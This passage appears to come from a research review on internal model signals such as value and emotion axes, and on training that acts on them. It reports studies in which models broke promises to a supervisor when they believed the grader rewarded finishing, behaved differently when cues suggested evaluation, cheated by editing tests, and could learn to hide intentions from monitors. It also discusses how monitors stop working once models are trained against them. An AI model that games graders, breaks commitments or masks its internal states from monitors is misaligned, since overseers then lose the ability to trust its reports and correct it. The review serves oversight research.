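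The axis also distinguishes correct from incorrect answers on unrelated maths problems. It does the same for general-knowledge questions, even among answers the model was equally confident about. Steering toward punishment made models doubt themselves and refuse more requests. The vectors had these effects even in models that had never seen the maze, so Han and colleagues conclude that training used a scale that already existed. Most of the effects also appeared when they trained the models on examples instead of rewards.

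But the maze training did change what the scale responded to. In models without it, the reading was unrelated to the maze's goals. After training, the reading rose for the ruler, the rewarded symbol, and the researchers got the same effects when they swapped the symbols and rewarded a different one. So an inspector would see a similar reading for a correct proof and for an arbitrarily chosen symbol.

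The signal kept its old meaning alongside the new one, at least in this small maze. After the training, the reading still separated correct from incorrect answers, which is somewhat reassuring. But an inspector could no longer assume that a high reading meant the model was right about something.

### Words that make a model confident

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built a related signal in *The Value Axis* without training the model. With Claude's help, they wrote 300 conversations in which a player edits paragraphs to satisfy a secret rule, such as "include a dash", and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. They fed these conversations to Qwen3-8B. Once the player has worked out the rule, each new paragraph contains a point where the text first satisfies it. To get the value axis, they subtracted the model's average activity before that point from its average activity after it.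 The axis should show whether the current attempt is on track.

The axis also works outside the game. On competition maths problems, the reading drops just before the model writes something like "Wait" and changes its approach. Correct code gets higher readings than the same code with its lines shuffled, and somewhat higher readings than code with subtle bugs. Steering toward high value makes the model backtrack less and explain its code less, and steering toward low value has the opposite effect.

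The researchers then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer one arbitrary word each, such as "keyboard" or "vase". They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Although this training made no explicit use of the value axis, the preferred word had the highest reading of the options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%, which was about chance. When the word appeared in ordinary sentences, its reading also rose about 24 times as much as the reading for control words.

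That makes the axis a fairly poor detector of the preference itself. The trained models picked their preferred word 88% of the time, so in many trials they picked it even though another word had a higher reading.

The side effects are more worrying. Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of the trained models to use their preferred word in the names in a coding problem. The models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, much as they did when the researchers steered them toward high value. Models that had learned to avoid a word wrote longer programs with more comments when they had to use it. In one example, a model that preferred "keyboard" gave wrong answers to a problem about divisors both with that word and with the control word "harmonica". It wrote a one-line formula and a brief explanation when using "keyboard", and a much longer explanation when using "harmonica".

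So a word with no bearing on the task, such as a variable name, can make a model act as if its work were going well. The measurements covered length and comments, not correctness, so they don't show that the code got worse. But the variable name did lead the model to leave out more comments, which reviewers rely on.

The same study found that training on questions and answers from a benchmark raised the readings on new questions from that benchmark but not on questions from a different one. This may be appropriate, since a model should become more confident about things it has learned to do. A useful test would be to train the model on wrong answers. If the readings rose just as much, they would be following the training rather than the model's accuracy.

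Readings on the value axis can also rise when a model sees signs that it is being tested. Jiang and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to treat mentions of a fictional company, Wood Labs, as a sign of evaluation and to code differently in response. Its readings were about 0.7 standard deviations higher on coding prompts that mentioned Wood Labs than on ordinary ones, while the model without that training showed almost no difference. The trained model may have linked evaluation with reward, or the evaluations may have had clearer criteria for success.

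Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot and is rewarded in training for scanning barcodes. If the training works as it did in these experiments, the robot's "on track" reading could rise whenever it scans a parcel, even if it then drives away with the parcel still on board. The reading might correctly estimate how much reward the robot will get, but an inspector would be wrong to take it as a sign of good work.

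Jiang and colleagues built a second axis from the same conversations by comparing paragraphs from before and after the player first received approval. Steering this second axis on an option in the user's message raised the rate at which the model chose that option from 37.7% to 44.1%, but steering the value axis there did not raise it. The value axis seems to measure the model's confidence in its own attempt, and the second axis something closer to how good an option is, so an inspector who wants to know what a model likes would need the second axis.

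### Training Gemma to stay calm

In both of these studies, the internal signal changed as a side effect of training for something else. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, aimed their training at emotional expression. Google's Gemma models tend to become distressed when a user keeps rejecting their answers. In one test, the model has to make 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without getting 150 as an intermediate result, which is impossible, and the user keeps telling it to try again. Another language model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. In eight-turn conversations, Gemma 27B scored 5 or more over 70% of the time, while models from outside the Gemma and Gemini families did so less than 1% of the time.

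The researchers paired 280 frustrated replies with calm replies to the same puzzles and used direct preference optimisation to make Gemma prefer the calm ones. Across all their tests, the share of replies rated 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%. The share also fell on ordinary text questions, although the training used only number puzzles. Gemma's scores on maths, science and reasoning tests didn't fall, so it hadn't simply learned to give up on hard problems.

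Training Gemma only to imitate calm replies, without frustrated ones for comparison, did not make it calmer. One version became slightly more emotional, possibly because it also learned to write much longer replies, which left more room for emotional language.

The training target was a judge's rating of the text, which is a proxy. The judge gave a frustration rating of 0 to one preferred reply that included the words "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". Gemma therefore learned to produce what the judge counted as calm, which may differ a little from what a person would call calm.

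Soligo and colleagues checked whether the training had changed more than Gemma's wording. First, they repeated the training on selected layers. Training the last 20 layers did little, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training the whole model. If Gemma had only learned to filter its words just before output, training the last layers should have been enough.

Second, they looked for emotion in the model's internal activity. They converted the activity at each layer into scores for the words it would favour, then averaged the scores of emotion words for each of six basic emotions, using about 1,200 words in all. They gave both versions of Gemma the same frustrated conversations, so the text could not explain a difference in the scores. Scores for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the central layers of the original version, and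 at about 0.5 in the trained version.

This is decent evidence that the training changed something inside the model, but the second check is less independent than it looks. The training made Gemma less likely to produce emotional words, and the check measures emotion by how strongly the internal activity favours those words. A state that still affected Gemma's decisions but no longer favoured words like "angry" would score low. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that they would have difficulty detecting hidden emotions, because they can compare an internal reading only with the emotion in the text.

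The fix is much better at keeping Gemma from entering a spiral of distress than at getting it out of one. When the researchers had Gemma continue a very distressed reply from partway through, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated. That rate was lower than the original Gemma's and similar to that of the model before any assistant training.

Soligo and colleagues recommend against relying on this kind of fix in more capable models. Gemma's breakdowns, which can end in strings of nonsense and crying faces, suggest that it can't manage its emotional display strategically. A more capable model might learn to sound calm while anger at a user still influenced its actions, so developers would lose a warning sign without fixing the problem. Soligo and colleagues also question whether emotional expression should be close to zero, since some frustration may be a reasonable response to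 a user who rejects every correct answer.

### Could calm training teach concealment?

Sofroniew and colleagues argue that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to mask them, which could generalise into other kinds of deception. They would prefer models to show such states openly. Their steering experiments don't test whether suppression has these effects, so the claim remains an argument rather than an experimental result.

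There is some indirect evidence about what happens when training acts on such a signal. Steering Claude toward "desperate" sometimes increased cheating while the text stayed composed, so the internal signal and the wording can differ. Soligo and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that a model penalised for bad intentions in its written reasoning can learn to hide them and keep cheating.

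The results from Gemma are the closest thing to a direct test of concealment, and they count against it, since the internal readings fell along with the emotional wording. But Gemma is one fairly weak model, and the results are little evidence about a model that is able to hide something and could benefit from doing so.

Researchers could test this by giving the same calm training to several models of increasing ability, then giving each one a coding task with contradictory tests. If training removes the cause of the distress, the models should sound calmer and cheat less. If it teaches them to conceal the distress, they should sound calmer but cheat about as often as before. Researchers could measure cheating by counting edits to the tests, which, unlike the word scores, doesn't depend on emotional language.

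### A reading as one more score to please

A model may also learn to care about being judged well, whatever the judge is measuring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, in which a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. The paper's definition of a grader includes a monitor that watches a model after its release, so it could also include an inspector who reads emotion signals.

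Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like a helpful one as long as the grader rewards helping. The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents that described a grader that rewarded completing tasks by any means and a company leadership that insisted on honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the roles reversed. Then they gave both copies a coding task in which the model first had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't finish without it.

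They used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of promise-breaking:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty was rewarded, but far less honest when it believed that finishing was rewarded. A developer who tested it only under the first belief would have seen only the improvement.

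The same thing happened with choices that have no moral content, such as which quotation marks to use in code. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, the company and a fictional EU law, while its choices among those three changed much less. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat. The average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

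These experiments measured models' behavior, not their internal readings, so they don't show that a model can adjust an emotion signal to please an inspector. A model could easily change how it describes its state, but changing its activity would require some control over that activity, which training might produce without the model ever reasoning about it. Researchers could test this with Højmark and colleagues' method. They could train one copy of a model on documents in which the monitor prefers calm readings and another on documents in which the monitor prefers candid signs of trouble, then compare the copies' readings on the same impossible task. They would also need copies trained on documents in which users, not the monitor, have those preferences, because reading about calm might itself change the readings.

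For now, internal signals can reveal things that the text doesn't. Højmark and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. That monitor would be less useful if developers started rewarding the model for not triggering it. A reader commenting on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a forum post about the research, asked whether the method it describes works partly because nobody has used it in training yet.

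Some people already treat measures of this kind as targets. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* describes "euphorics", inputs that researchers optimised to raise a model's measured wellbeing. Removing the input easily undoes the effect, but training the model's weights toward a higher score would not be easy to undo. davidafrica describes using the welfare axis as both "a meter and an optimization target".

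### Keeping a signal out of training

A developer who finds a useful warning signal could refuse to train on it, train on it and check the result by other means, or change whatever produces it. Invented numbers help compare the first two options. Suppose a company trains 1,000 versions of a model, 100 of which have a serious fault, and a monitor catches 90 of those. In this example, training against the monitor fixes half of the versions it catches, while the other half stay faulty but no longer trigger it. A separate check catches 60% of the faulty versions that the monitor misses.

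| What the company does | Fixed | Caught but not fixed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the monitor, never trains on it | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Does the same and adds the separate check | 0 | 96 | 4 |
| Trains until the monitor is quiet | 45 | 0 | 55 |
| Trains, then adds the separate check | 45 | 33 | 22 |

Training on the monitor nearly halves the number of faulty versions, from 100 to 55, but more than quintuples the number that go undetected. Fixing a larger share would narrow the gap, but under these assumptions training on the signal can never leave fewer faults undetected than monitoring alone. The argument for training is that it repairs some of the faulty versions, while a company that only monitors has to find another way to deal with the 96 it has caught.

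A company that decides not to train on a signal has to do more than leave it out of the reward. Choosing which version to release by its readings also selects on the signal, as with the company that ships its calmest delivery robots. Filtering training data by the signal does the same, as does adjusting the training settings until an alarm stops. A strict rule would cover all of these and require the company to record every decision that used the readings. The company can still reject a version that sets off the alarm, but each round of rejecting, adjusting and trying again puts a little more selection pressure on the signal.

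Even a strict rule has a gap. Højmark and colleagues changed their models' behaviour with documents alone, and no grader rewarded the models for following them. A model that learns from public text could likewise learn that developers watch for desperation, because researchers publish their monitoring methods. Companies can remove such papers from the training data, but they are unlikely to find every discussion of them.

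If a company does train on a signal, its separate checks need to fail in different ways from the signal. A second probe trained on the same emotional stories would probably stop responding when the first did. Counting what the model did, such as how often it edited forbidden tests, is safer. The people who run the checks should keep the details from those who run the training, and expect to replace a check once the company has retrained the model against that check's results a few times. Højmark and colleagues, in their shorter account, recommend auditing versions of the model saved during training as well as the finished one, which could show when the signal stopped matching the model's behaviour.

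The company also has to check that a signal still works after any training, including training that didn't act on the signal. It could keep a few hundred cases with known answers, such as pairs of correct and broken programs, and check whether the readings still distinguish them. Some cases should include something that training recently rewarded, used where it does no good. If a reading rises for correct code and also for a pointless use of "keyboard", it no longer measures only whether the code is correct.

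Developers can avoid training on the signal directly by changing the situations and data that produce the distress. Soligo and colleagues prefer this approach, and Sofroniew and colleagues suggest adding early training text in which characters stay resilient under pressure. This might work, because a developer's ordinary choices can evidently make a large difference to how much distress a model expresses. Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts before assistant training, which then raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. Nobody outside the companies knows which choices matter, though.

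Reassuring the model in the prompt is an easier way to change the situation, but it helped only partly. It cut Gemma's average frustration score from 4.3 to 2 in three-turn conversations, though 10.5% of the replies still scored 5 or more.

New training data could also teach concealment by accident. A story in which a programmer stays outwardly composed while the tests keep failing might teach a model to be calm, or only to write calmly. Developers would do better to choose stories in which the programmer notices the failure, says so and stops, and to give the model tasks where reporting that something is impossible earns full marks. They would still want the reading for "this is going badly" to rise when the work goes badly. If that reading also falls after training, the model may be calmer because it has become worse at recognizing its own failures.
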